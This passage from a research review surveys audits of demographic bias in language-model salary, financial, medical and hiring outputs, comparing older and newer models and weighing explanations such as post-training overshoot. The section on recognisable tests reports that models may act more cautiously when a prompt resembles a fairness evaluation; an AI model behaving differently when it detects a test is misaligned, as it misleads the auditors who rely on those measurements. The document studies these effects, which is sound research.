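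The headline percentages, which come from the 1,404 responses in which neither district nor caste varied, also depend on a few large estimates. The medians for men and women in that set are much closer. The median man started with 8 percent more than the median woman and ended with 20 percent more. Most of the gap therefore seems to have existed before the advice when measured by averages, but to have appeared afterwards when measured by medians.

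The differences by caste also came from both assumptions and forecasts. Members of the Scheduled Castes (the official term for the groups once called untouchable) were projected to end with 114,000 rupees less than people in the General category. Smaller projected gains accounted for 26,500 rupees of that gap, and a lower assumed starting point accounted for the rest.

### The question and the label

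Men and women may also ask different questions. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) at MIT Sloan and Stanford separated the effect of the question from the effect of the asker's gender. They had 1,000 US adults describe their finances and write requests for spending and investing advice. They gave these prompts to GPT-5.2, used a language model to turn the advice into amounts, and simulated the lives of people who followed it every year. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar main results.

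In the March 2026 version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues report that simulated people who used women's prompts had $59,890, or 4.1 percent, less wealth at age 60 than those who used men's. Both groups saved almost the same amount, but the model advised those using women's prompts to hold 3.48 percentage points less in risky assets, mainly stocks. The gap by experience was larger, with people whose prompts came from users new to AI financial advice ending with 5.7 percent less wealth than those whose prompts came from experienced users.

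To find the cause of the gender gap, the researchers took the 83 percent of prompts that did not mention gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

risky share = a × (written by a woman) + b × (labelled as a woman) + age, income and job group + error.

The writer's effect, a, was −0.92 percentage points and the label's effect, b, was −0.54, so about two thirds of the gap came from what people wrote and one third from the label. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used "strategy" and "crypto". Race labels had essentially no effect.

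An ordinary audit with matched pairs would detect only the 0.54 points, because it gives both people the same question. The split may not hold for everyone. The two effects add up to 1.46 points, less than half of the 3.48-point gap in the full set of prompts. The gap was also larger among people who mentioned their gender unprompted.

It is also unclear whether fewer stocks means worse advice. Stocks raised average wealth in the simulation, but they carry more risk, and a cautious investor may prefer to hold fewer. Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether GPT-5.2's advice reflected a reasonable estimate of risk tolerance or a stereotype. Testing the labels on prompts that state the person's risk tolerance would help distinguish these explanations.

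### Why some audits find higher figures for women

The table compares the gender results, including those of Tonneau and colleagues from their test of several cues.

| Audit | Models | Identity cue | Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorokovikova | Four older models, including GPT-4o mini | Explicit statement | Opening salary request | Lower in many cases |
| Born, second experiment | Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Name and pronoun | Target salary | $1,594 to $15,915 lower |
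| Tonneau | GPT-5.2 and two small open models | Four kinds | Salary to request | From 2.4% lower to 0.7% higher |
| Nair | Nine models, including GPT-5.4 | Explicit statement | Pay, raises and prices | Direction depends on the model |
| Mahajan | GPT-4o | Explicit statement | Assumed and projected resources | Lower |
| Choukhmane | GPT-5.2 | Explicit statement | Share in risky assets | 0.54 points lower |

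Whether women or men get lower figures may depend partly on how the audit signals gender. Audits that made the person's gender obvious mostly found lower figures for women. Kearney and colleagues at Oxford instead used earlier conversations, which usually signal gender more weakly, and found that Llama 3 gave women slightly higher salaries. But the cue can't be the whole explanation, because Nair and colleagues stated gender explicitly and found that Kimi K2.5 gave men the lowest figures of any gender. The age of the model does not explain the direction of the difference, since both GPT-4o mini and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women lower figures.

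The amount of detail probably matters too. Born and Sorokovikova both gave the models few details. In the GPT-4 audit by Salinas and colleagues, the gender gap in lawyers' salaries almost disappeared when the prompt included a previous salary. Among the audits in the table, only Tonneau and colleagues put the same salary question to the same model with different cues, and changing the cue reversed some of the small gaps. Running the Harvard and MIT prompts after real conversations, on the same four models, would test the effect of the cue directly.

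### The argument from real pay gaps

One defence of the models is that women earn less than men on average, so a lower figure for women may accurately reflect the market. Mahajan's data give some support to the factual part of this defence. GPT-4o's estimates for each Indian state closely followed the state's income per person, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, so models evidently use real economic patterns when they fill in missing facts.

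The size of the salary gaps fits poorly with the defence that models are reflecting a real pay gap. Born and colleagues gave four models the same candidates in the same labour market, and Claude's gap was ten times Llama's, so both can't be accurate. The average difference between all men and all women is also the wrong benchmark, because it partly reflects differences in occupation and experience, which the audit held constant. A real gap would also favour the same group in comparable jobs, but the models that Nair and colleagues tested often ranked the groups differently from prompt to prompt.

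Evidence from an audit of hiring decisions is more ambiguous. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models usually rated women as more qualified and more hireable than men but proposed lower pay for them. Lower ratings therefore don't explain the lower pay. But a model that copied a discriminatory labour market would also underpay well-qualified women, so the result doesn't refute the defence.

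Even an accurate prediction of pay can be bad advice on what to request. Nair and colleagues distinguish between asking what pay to expect and asking what counter-offer to make. Suppose an employer will pay up to $100,000 for a job, and women in it earn $95,000 on average because they have asked for less. Telling a woman that women in the job earn about $95,000 is accurate, but advising her to request that amount costs her $5,000 and helps keep the average where it is.

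Born and colleagues give a similar reply to the claim that models merely reflect women's preference for flexible work. They argue that applying a group's average to someone who hasn't stated her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. They also cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms differed less once the long-term cost in pay was made clear.

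The defence would be stronger if employers were more likely to withdraw an offer from a woman than from a man who asked for the same amount. Asking for less might then give her higher expected pay. None of these audits measured how employers respond. A model that suggests a lower figure because of this risk should explain the risk to the candidate so that she can decide whether to take it. An auditor could test the simpler version of the defence by adding the employer's published pay range to every prompt. Any remaining gap would be hard to attribute to the model's estimate of what the job pays.

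## What audits of health advice have found

Most health audits test decisions rather than advice. The model plays a doctor reading a case, and the identity cue describes the patient, who never talks to the model. There are two main exceptions. In the yes-or-no questions from Oxford, models were more likely to tell most non-White users to see a doctor. In the later test of several cues, the direction of the racial gap depended on the cue. A model that rates two patients' pain equally when it plays a doctor might still reassure one of them more when each asks it for help directly.

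### Pain treatment

In the United States, racial and ethnic minority patients receive less pain treatment than White patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether language models repeat this pattern. The study began with four open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Llama 3.2. Anyone can download such models, and hospitals increasingly run them on their own computers to protect privacy.

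Each model played an emergency physician and read six short cases, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. The patient was a man or woman from one of four racial groups, and the case either stated the group or signalled it with one of two names per group. The model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the models copied it every time. A copied rating can't reveal a disparity, so the researchers replaced it with a description of the patient's behaviour.

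A second study, run in November 2026, covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as with reasoning switched on. Most configurations also answered 50 cases that a clinician had written for the public dataset Q-Pain, deciding in each whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. The second analysis drew on 58,080 responses.

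In the first study, no difference between White men and any other group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and in the second, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after the study-wide correction. The table shows how large a disparity could still exist given the Q-Pain results. Each row covers 238 comparisons with White men.

| Outcome | Equivalent within a narrow margin | Margin that covers all 238 |
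|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 237, within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 170, within 5 percentage points | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose recommended | 118, within 5 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |

The result for pain ratings is strong, but the one for opioids is much weaker. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases offered White men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, which left little room for another group to be offered one more often. With only six cases, the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in its opioid results.

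Six differences were significant under a looser correction, applied separately to each configuration, cue and outcome. All six favoured Black patients over White men, and all came from open-weight models when the prompt explicitly stated the patient's race. The largest opioid gap was in DeepSeek with reasoning, which offered an opioid to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men. Young and Matthews suggest that training may make models especially careful when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

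Recommendations differed far more between models than between demographic groups. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose to White men in 6 percent of responses, and Llama 3.2 did so in 93 percent. A hospital that switched models could change its patients' treatment much more than any disparity in the audit would.

### Matched random seeds

Most of the comparisons used matched random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random draws a model uses to pick its words. If both patients' prompts run with the same seed, an unlucky draw tends to affect both answers and cancels out of the difference. In symbols, if A and B are the two answers,

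Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

and sharing a seed helps by making the covariance positive.

When race and sex were explicit, changing the patient's identity changed Ministral 3's decision on strong opioids in 7.6 percent of pairs with the same seed and 18.8 percent of pairs with different seeds. Sending the identical prompt twice with different seeds changed the decision in 17.1 percent of pairs. The 18.8 and 17.1 percent figures are close, and comparing them is fair because both include the effect of changing the seed.

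Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight model Beam could not use matched seeds. Of the 22 configurations that could, 11 showed no benefit, including every one with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. Long chains of reasoning probably diverge early, after which the same draws no longer produce matching words. Matched seeds also can't make up for having too few cases. With six cases, all the differences point the same way by chance in 2 of 64 arrangements, so p can't fall below 0.031 and no result could survive correction for seven comparisons.

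When the audit used names to indicate demographic group, with two names per group, Gemma 3 seemed to rate other groups' pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of this difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points above those for Greg Baker but only 0.01 above those for Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker to represent White men might have reported a bias against them.

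Young and Matthews say that their null result does not cover longer medical notes, dialect, insurance status or free-text reasoning. Each prompt presented a short, tidy case and requested a few fields and one sentence of explanation. TechTarget describes an audit of 10 psychiatric cases that suggests why free text matters. Clinical and social psychologists reviewed the models' answers and found the diagnoses fairly consistent, but the models often proposed different treatments when the case stated or implied that the patient was Black.

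### Earlier audits that found differences

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases from NEJM Healer, a training tool for doctors. They varied the patient's race and gender, ran each version 25 times, and asked for likely diagnoses, further tests and treatment. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the study is still often cited.

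GPT-4's ranking of the correct diagnosis differed significantly by race or gender in seven of the 19 cases. In one, a sexually active teenager with a sore throat had infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked this first for every White patient, but for only 84 percent of Black men and 64 percent of Hispanic and Asian men, for whom it often ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first instead. Across all the cases, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI, 9 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White patients.

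In a separate heart case, GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 71 percent of responses about a man and 58 percent of responses about a woman. The differences did not always follow common stereotypes. When asked whether a patient was exaggerating their pain, GPT-4 gave its highest agreement ratings for White men (3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5) and its lowest for Black women (2.24). No group did worse in every case, so an average over the 19 cases could have hidden many of the differences that Zack and colleagues found.

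Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023) also tested GPT-4, on diagnosis and triage, in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*. They found no significant racial difference in diagnostic accuracy, according to the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*. They used typical cases, while Zack and colleagues chose NEJM Healer partly because its cases are harder. Harder cases leave more room for a patient's identity to affect the answer, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

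Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much larger audit in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reported in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) that models recommended CT scans and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often advised no further testing for those with a low income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

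The most quoted figure is that language models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but secondary accounts differ on the comparison. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) compares the rate with what was clinically indicated, while *AI health literacy* compares it with the rate for other groups. The first comparison describes excessive referral, but under the second, the other groups could have got too few assessments.

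Two later audits of decisions show that the size and direction of this disparity depend on the complaint. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* covers 136,000 responses from ten models. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for the control group, and 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients. If the control rate were 20 percent, odds 1.5 times as high would mean a rate of about 27 percent, which is much less than a sixfold increase.

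In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 100 invented emergency cases, each in a neutral version and with each of 33 descriptions of the patient. Some marginalised groups got fewer mental health referrals. The gaps were largest in ambiguous cases.

These findings don't contradict the pain audit, which did not test income, housing, sexual orientation or mental health referrals. But they show that a null result on one clinical task is weak evidence about another. This also applies to the hiring, lending and triage audit, which used several of the same kinds of model and detected no gap in triage decisions.

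### When a clinical difference is warranted

A difference is warranted when belonging to the group changes what the best care would be. Sometimes it changes which conditions are possible, which is why Zack and colleagues excluded cases of lower abdominal pain. More often it changes how likely a condition is. Bayes' rule combines that likelihood with the symptoms:

odds of disease after the symptom = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

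The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the symptom is among people with the disease than among people without it.

Suppose a disease affects 2 percent of group A and 1 percent of group B, and a symptom has a likelihood ratio of 5. A patient with the symptom has a 9.3 percent chance of the disease in group A and a 4.8 percent chance in group B. If a scan is worthwhile only above a 7 percent chance, the patient in group A should have one and the patient in group B should not. If the threshold is 3 percent, both should. A blood result with a likelihood ratio of 20, assuming it is independent of the symptom, would raise the chances to 67 and 50 percent, so both patients should have the scan at either threshold. More clinical detail therefore often removes the reason to treat the groups differently.

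A model can also exaggerate a real difference between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among women and people of African ancestry. When Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent 1,000 patients with the disease, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Prevalence also did not explain GPT-4's diagnoses in the teaching cases, because the model did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for groups in which that disease is more common.

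The audits rely on clinicians to judge which differences are warranted. Zack and colleagues used the diagnosis lists that expert instructors had written for each case, but acknowledge that the experts might have written different lists for different groups. At Oxford, one doctor checked the medical questions. Clinicians can share the biases that an audit is meant to detect. Young and Matthews cite research on White medical students and junior doctors, half of whom believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ. Those who believed the myths also gave lower pain ratings to a Black patient. An auditor could therefore ask several clinicians about each question and report the disputed ones separately.

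Even when two patients need the same care, it can be hard to tell which of them benefits from a difference in advice. If a model refers one group more often, it may be better at recognising that group's illnesses, or it may be applying a lower threshold to them. As with valid and invalid legal claims, an auditor can tell these apart by counting both missed referrals and unnecessary ones. Suppose a model refers 90 percent of group A patients who need a referral and 80 percent of group B patients who need one, along with 20 percent of the patients in each group who don't. Group A is getting better care. If the model instead refers 40 percent of the group A patients who don't need a referral, it is probably applying a lower threshold to group A, which catches more illness but sends more healthy people to appointments.

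Q-Pain can't separate these explanations, because the expert's answer in all 50 cases is to offer an opioid at the low dose. DeepSeek offers opioids to Black men more often, which is closer to that answer, but the audit can't show whether the model would also offer them opioids more often when it should not.

Extra attention can also be misdirected. In a case of breathlessness caused by a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety higher for women than for men. It still ranked the clot first, but a doctor influenced by the higher ranking of anxiety might investigate the clot less urgently. Similarly, a mental health assessment could help a distressed patient, or it could distract staff from the injury that brought the patient to the emergency department.

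### How patients write

These audits use tidy case summaries, but people seldom write that way when they ask a chatbot for help. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic language, and swapped or removed words that indicated gender. The changes made four models, including GPT-4, more likely to recommend managing the problem at home. The errors that reduced care affected women more than men.

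Someone writing in a second language may make more typing errors, and an anxious patient may sound more dramatic. If a model answers such messages with advice to stay at home more often, groups that write them more often will get less care, even if the model never infers who they are.

### Which doctor the model recommends

A patient may also ask a model to choose a doctor, in which case the identity cue belongs to the doctor. In August 2026, *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) reported an audit of this kind of advice. Six small open-weight models and GPT-4o mini, all outdated by then, each chose one of five fictional family doctors for a patient who was new in town, had a chronic condition or was paying without insurance.

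The researchers randomly varied each doctor's patient rating, number of reviews, fee, experience and other details, and used names to signal gender and ethnicity. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let them measure the effect of each detail separately, because no detail was systematically linked to another. They scored 40,068 responses across 3,024 sets of five doctors and further tests of format and order. On average, a doctor had a 20 percent chance of being selected.

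| Change to the doctor's profile | Change in chance of selection, in percentage points | Equivalent fee reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 | $157 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 | n/a |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | $42 |
| Woman's name instead of man's | +2.5 | $12.50 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 | $14 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 | $14 |
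| Black name instead of White | +1.3 | $7 |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 (not significant) | $1 |

The last column divides each effect by the effect of one dollar. Doctors lost 20.0 points when their fee rose by $100, or 0.2 points per dollar, so 2.5 points are equivalent to a fee difference of about $12.50. The models therefore relied mainly on reputation and price, with a small preference for women and most minority groups. Doctors lost 6.2 points when they moved from first to fifth place on the list, more than twice the effect of gender.

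The gender and ethnicity effects are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. Gillani and Baig had planned to check that different names for the same group performed alike, and found that they did not. Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only four first names and four surnames, so a few unusually popular names could account for part of a group's advantage. The researchers advise against reading the figures as precise effects of ethnicity.

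They also counted how often a model abstained, either by declining to choose or by calling the doctors equal. They argue that abstaining is more defensible than choosing between otherwise comparable doctors based on a name. The models abstained in only 0.39 percent of responses. Their stated reasons mentioned gender or ethnicity at most 0.03 percent of the time, so a patient reading those reasons would have no sign that the name had mattered.

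The low abstention rate is weak evidence that models let names break ties, because no two doctors in a set had identical profiles. A model could usually choose by a better rating or a lower fee, and a patient who asked for a recommendation would expect one. An auditor could test for tie-breaking by showing a model doctors who differ only in name and telling it that it may call them equal. In the hiring audit that allowed equal ranks, models ranked applicants equally whenever their applications were otherwise identical.

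## How measured disparities differ between older and newer models

Audits of older models and audits of newer ones often reach different conclusions about which groups the models favour, but they usually also use different prompts. Gao and colleagues gave the same prompt to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They tested hiring decisions, and no published audit of advice appears to cover models from so many years.

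### One hiring prompt and fourteen models

Each model decided whether candidates should get a phone screen. It assessed 24,024 pairs of profiles, four pairs for each of 6,006 real US job postings. One profile in each pair had a distinctively White name and the other had a distinctively Black name. For 13 of the models, the study also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

In the table, a positive gap favours White names or men, and "n.s." marks a gap whose 95 percent interval includes zero. The "yes" rates come from the race test. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, probably a slip for 2025.)

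| Model | Release | "Yes" rate | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
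| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

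GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that favoured White names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. It answered "yes" for 91 percent of profiles, which left little room for groups to differ, so the percentage-point gap understates its racial disparity. It rejected about 10 percent of the profiles with Black names and 8 percent of those with White names. In log odds, that gap is about 0.26, roughly twice that of Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in percentage points.

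Nine later models significantly favoured Black names, though the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are not significant after a Bonferroni correction. Ten significantly favoured women, though the result for Gemma 4 is not significant after the correction.

Gao and colleagues see the clearest pattern in OpenAI's models, where the racial gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. They suggest that early models reproduced the bias in their training text, developers then overcorrected it, and better methods later brought the models close to neutral. Other companies' models don't follow this pattern. Between Anthropic's two models, the gender gap shrank from 5.80 points to 0.41 while the racial gap grew slightly. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

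The paper also reports that models that favour Black names tend to favour women too, as one would expect if a single training method caused both. That pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.31, but it is about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo.

The audit tested only one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which isn't enough to show how models in general behaved in 2023. The model's date is also uncertain. OpenRouter, one of the services the researchers used, dates the name to May 2023, but OpenAI may have changed the version behind it since. The researchers also used only one prompt and switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-oss-120b said "yes" to 13 percent of profiles in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although the profiles were similar. This difference suggests that something besides the names changed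 between the two runs, but Gao and colleagues do not explain it.

### Other audits of the same period

An earlier audit found the opposite bias in GPT-3.5. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

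The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5's disparities were about average among the eight models. They persisted when the researchers gave it only the résumés, and when they replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

Differences between the two audits could explain their conflicting results. The teaching applications were long and included interview transcripts, while the later audit used short profiles. A rating from 1 to 5 can also reveal preferences that don't show up in yes-or-no answers when a model says "yes" to nearly everyone. GPT-3.5 did not have one fixed bias that later models reversed.

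Other results from the period also conflict. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier hiring test, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries covered. Claude 2.0, another 2023 model, favoured women and non-white people in Anthropic's own audit of the model's decisions, whereas Salinas and colleagues found that GPT-4's advice mostly disadvantaged these groups.

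Newer models are more consistent with each other in which groups they favour. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model proposed features that might affect decisions, and software created versions of each application with and without the feature. The researchers counted a significant effect only if the model cited the feature in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision changed. All 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities.

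Those 43 effects are not all independent. In the hiring task, for example, six of the proposed features were different ways of changing a candidate's gender. The method also excludes any bias that a model openly cites, whichever group the bias favours. Still, the agreement across three tasks and several companies is good evidence that the direction is not specific to one prompt.

However, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, which summarises an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, reports that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

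### Stereotypes in invented characters

A study of creative writing found that stereotyping fell at first and then rose again. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had each of 12 models invent 10,000 characters. The prompt asked for "diverse user profiles" with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest.

The researchers then measured how strongly the first four traits predicted the last four, using Cramér's V:

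V = √(χ² / [n × min(k − 1, r − 1)]).

Here n is the number of characters, k and r are the numbers of categories, and χ² measures how far a table of, say, gender by occupation differs from what we would expect if the two were unrelated. V runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). To compare tables of different sizes, they rescaled V so that anything above 1 counts as very high. The table gives averages of the rescaled scores.

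| Model | All 16 combinations | Gender only | Ethnicity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.06 |

The overall score fell by 16 percent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then rose by 40 percent to GPT-5. The gender score was instead lowest in GPT-4. The smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5 nano, scored only 0.71 overall, so the increase varied among the new models.

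These scores describe invented characters, not how a model treats a person who asks for help. They also don't distinguish between associations that follow a stereotype and those that reverse one. GPT-5 gave 22 percent of its lesbian characters jobs in IT and software, up from an average of 3.7 percent in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. A deliberate effort to avoid stereotypes could therefore raise the scores.

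### Post-training that overshoots

In the published version of their audit, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the models lean towards women and minorities because developers trained them to avoid discrimination and went too far. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, among other things.

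*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested the effect of post-training most directly, by comparing ten pairs of models before and after it. Each model chose between two candidates in 70,800 comparisons covering 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. The table shows how much each feature changed the log odds of selection.

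| Feature | Before post-training | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Higher grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |

The fivefold increase is weaker evidence of overshooting than it seems, because the base models' choices were close to random and post-training made them respond more to everything on the résumé, including qualifications. Relative to the weight of qualifications, the advantage for women grew by only 10 to 48 percent, depending on the qualification used for comparison. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so in this test post-training enlarged an existing lean rather than reversing a bias against them.

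The result for disability suggests that the content of post-training matters. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, whose training data are public. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender, and 40 percent rarer than for race. This fits the larger penalty for disabled candidates, but a comparison of three groups in one dataset can't show that the shortage of such examples caused it.

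Post-training can also reverse a bias, though not in every model. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models and about 500 people how likely they would be, as landlords, to invite various applicants to a viewing. On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points below men. Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points below men before post-training and 0.05 points above men afterwards. Mistral 7B rated them 0.17 points above men before post-training and barely changed afterwards.

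Disparities triggered by less explicit cues seem harder to change. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that biases against African American English largely persisted after further training on human preferences, even when the researchers changed the base model or the preference data. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' responses to prompts combining a demographic group with an occupation, and found that post-training mostly left the ranking of the groups unchanged. If post-training overshoots, it seems to do so mainly in decisions where the person's group is easy to recognise.

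### Progress towards neutrality

Alternatively, developers may have learned to remove disparities without creating new ones. GPT-5.4-mini is the best example. Its 95 percent interval for race runs from −0.48 to +0.21 points, so the audit rules out a large gap under that prompt. The 2026 audit of hiring, lending and triage also found no significant disparities, though some of its tests could have missed small ones.

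A model with a gap near zero may still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two names different answers in 7.4 percent of pairs, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5.4-mini's differences nearly cancelled out, with answers favouring the White name in 871 pairs and the Black name in 904. Some of these differences may be random.

The evidence for an industry-wide trend is weaker. Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 both came out in 2026 and favoured Black names by more than a point.

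### Caution on recognisable tests

Models may also answer more carefully when a prompt resembles a fairness test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet treated groups almost equally under simple hiring prompts that warned against bias. The researchers then kept the warnings but added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these additions, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

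This supports the idea that simple tests can hide disparities. But the realistic prompts revealed a bias in favor of Black candidates and women. If the models had been concealing an old bias against these groups, the prompts should have revealed that instead. Caution could explain why some tests find no gap, but it doesn't explain a bias in this direction.

The added details might also have changed the task. A company description that mentions diversity could lead a model to favour minority candidates, and a stricter hiring standard changes how often the model answers "yes". Testing each detail separately, with and without a mention of diversity, would help distinguish these effects from those of the model recognising a test.

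Weeber, Hinz and colleagues argue that words such as "trans" trigger the socially desirable answers that models learned in post-training. They point out that the same models still followed stereotypes on BBQ, the benchmark about ambiguous situations. However, BBQ also names the groups, so naming a group can't be the only trigger. Models may also respond differently when asked to rate one applicant than when asked which of two people did something.

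### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results if an auditor changes one thing at a time.

| Test | If post-training overshoots | If models are becoming neutral | If models are cautious on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a model before and after fairness training | A lean towards women and minorities appears or grows | An existing gap shrinks towards zero | The gap changes mainly on prompts that resemble tests |
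| Replace a simple prompt with a realistic one | The lean remains | The gap stays near zero | A hidden gap appears |
| Announce that the prompt is a test | Little change | Little change | The gap shrinks, unless the model had already recognised the test |

The first comparison needs intermediate versions of a model, which developers of fully open models such as Olmo publish. A stronger experiment would train the same base model twice, with and without the examples about discrimination. If the lean appeared only with those examples, it would be direct evidence of overshooting. An auditor could copy the announcement in *Value Leakage*.

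More than one explanation could be true, and the mix may differ between obvious identity cues and subtle ones such as dialect.

### Why pay does not fit a single trend

The Harvard and MIT audit found lower salary recommendations for women in all four models it tested by name, including the 2026 models GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so models have not simply moved from favouring men to favouring women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gender gap in the hiring audit, so the same model can look neutral on one question and favour men on another.

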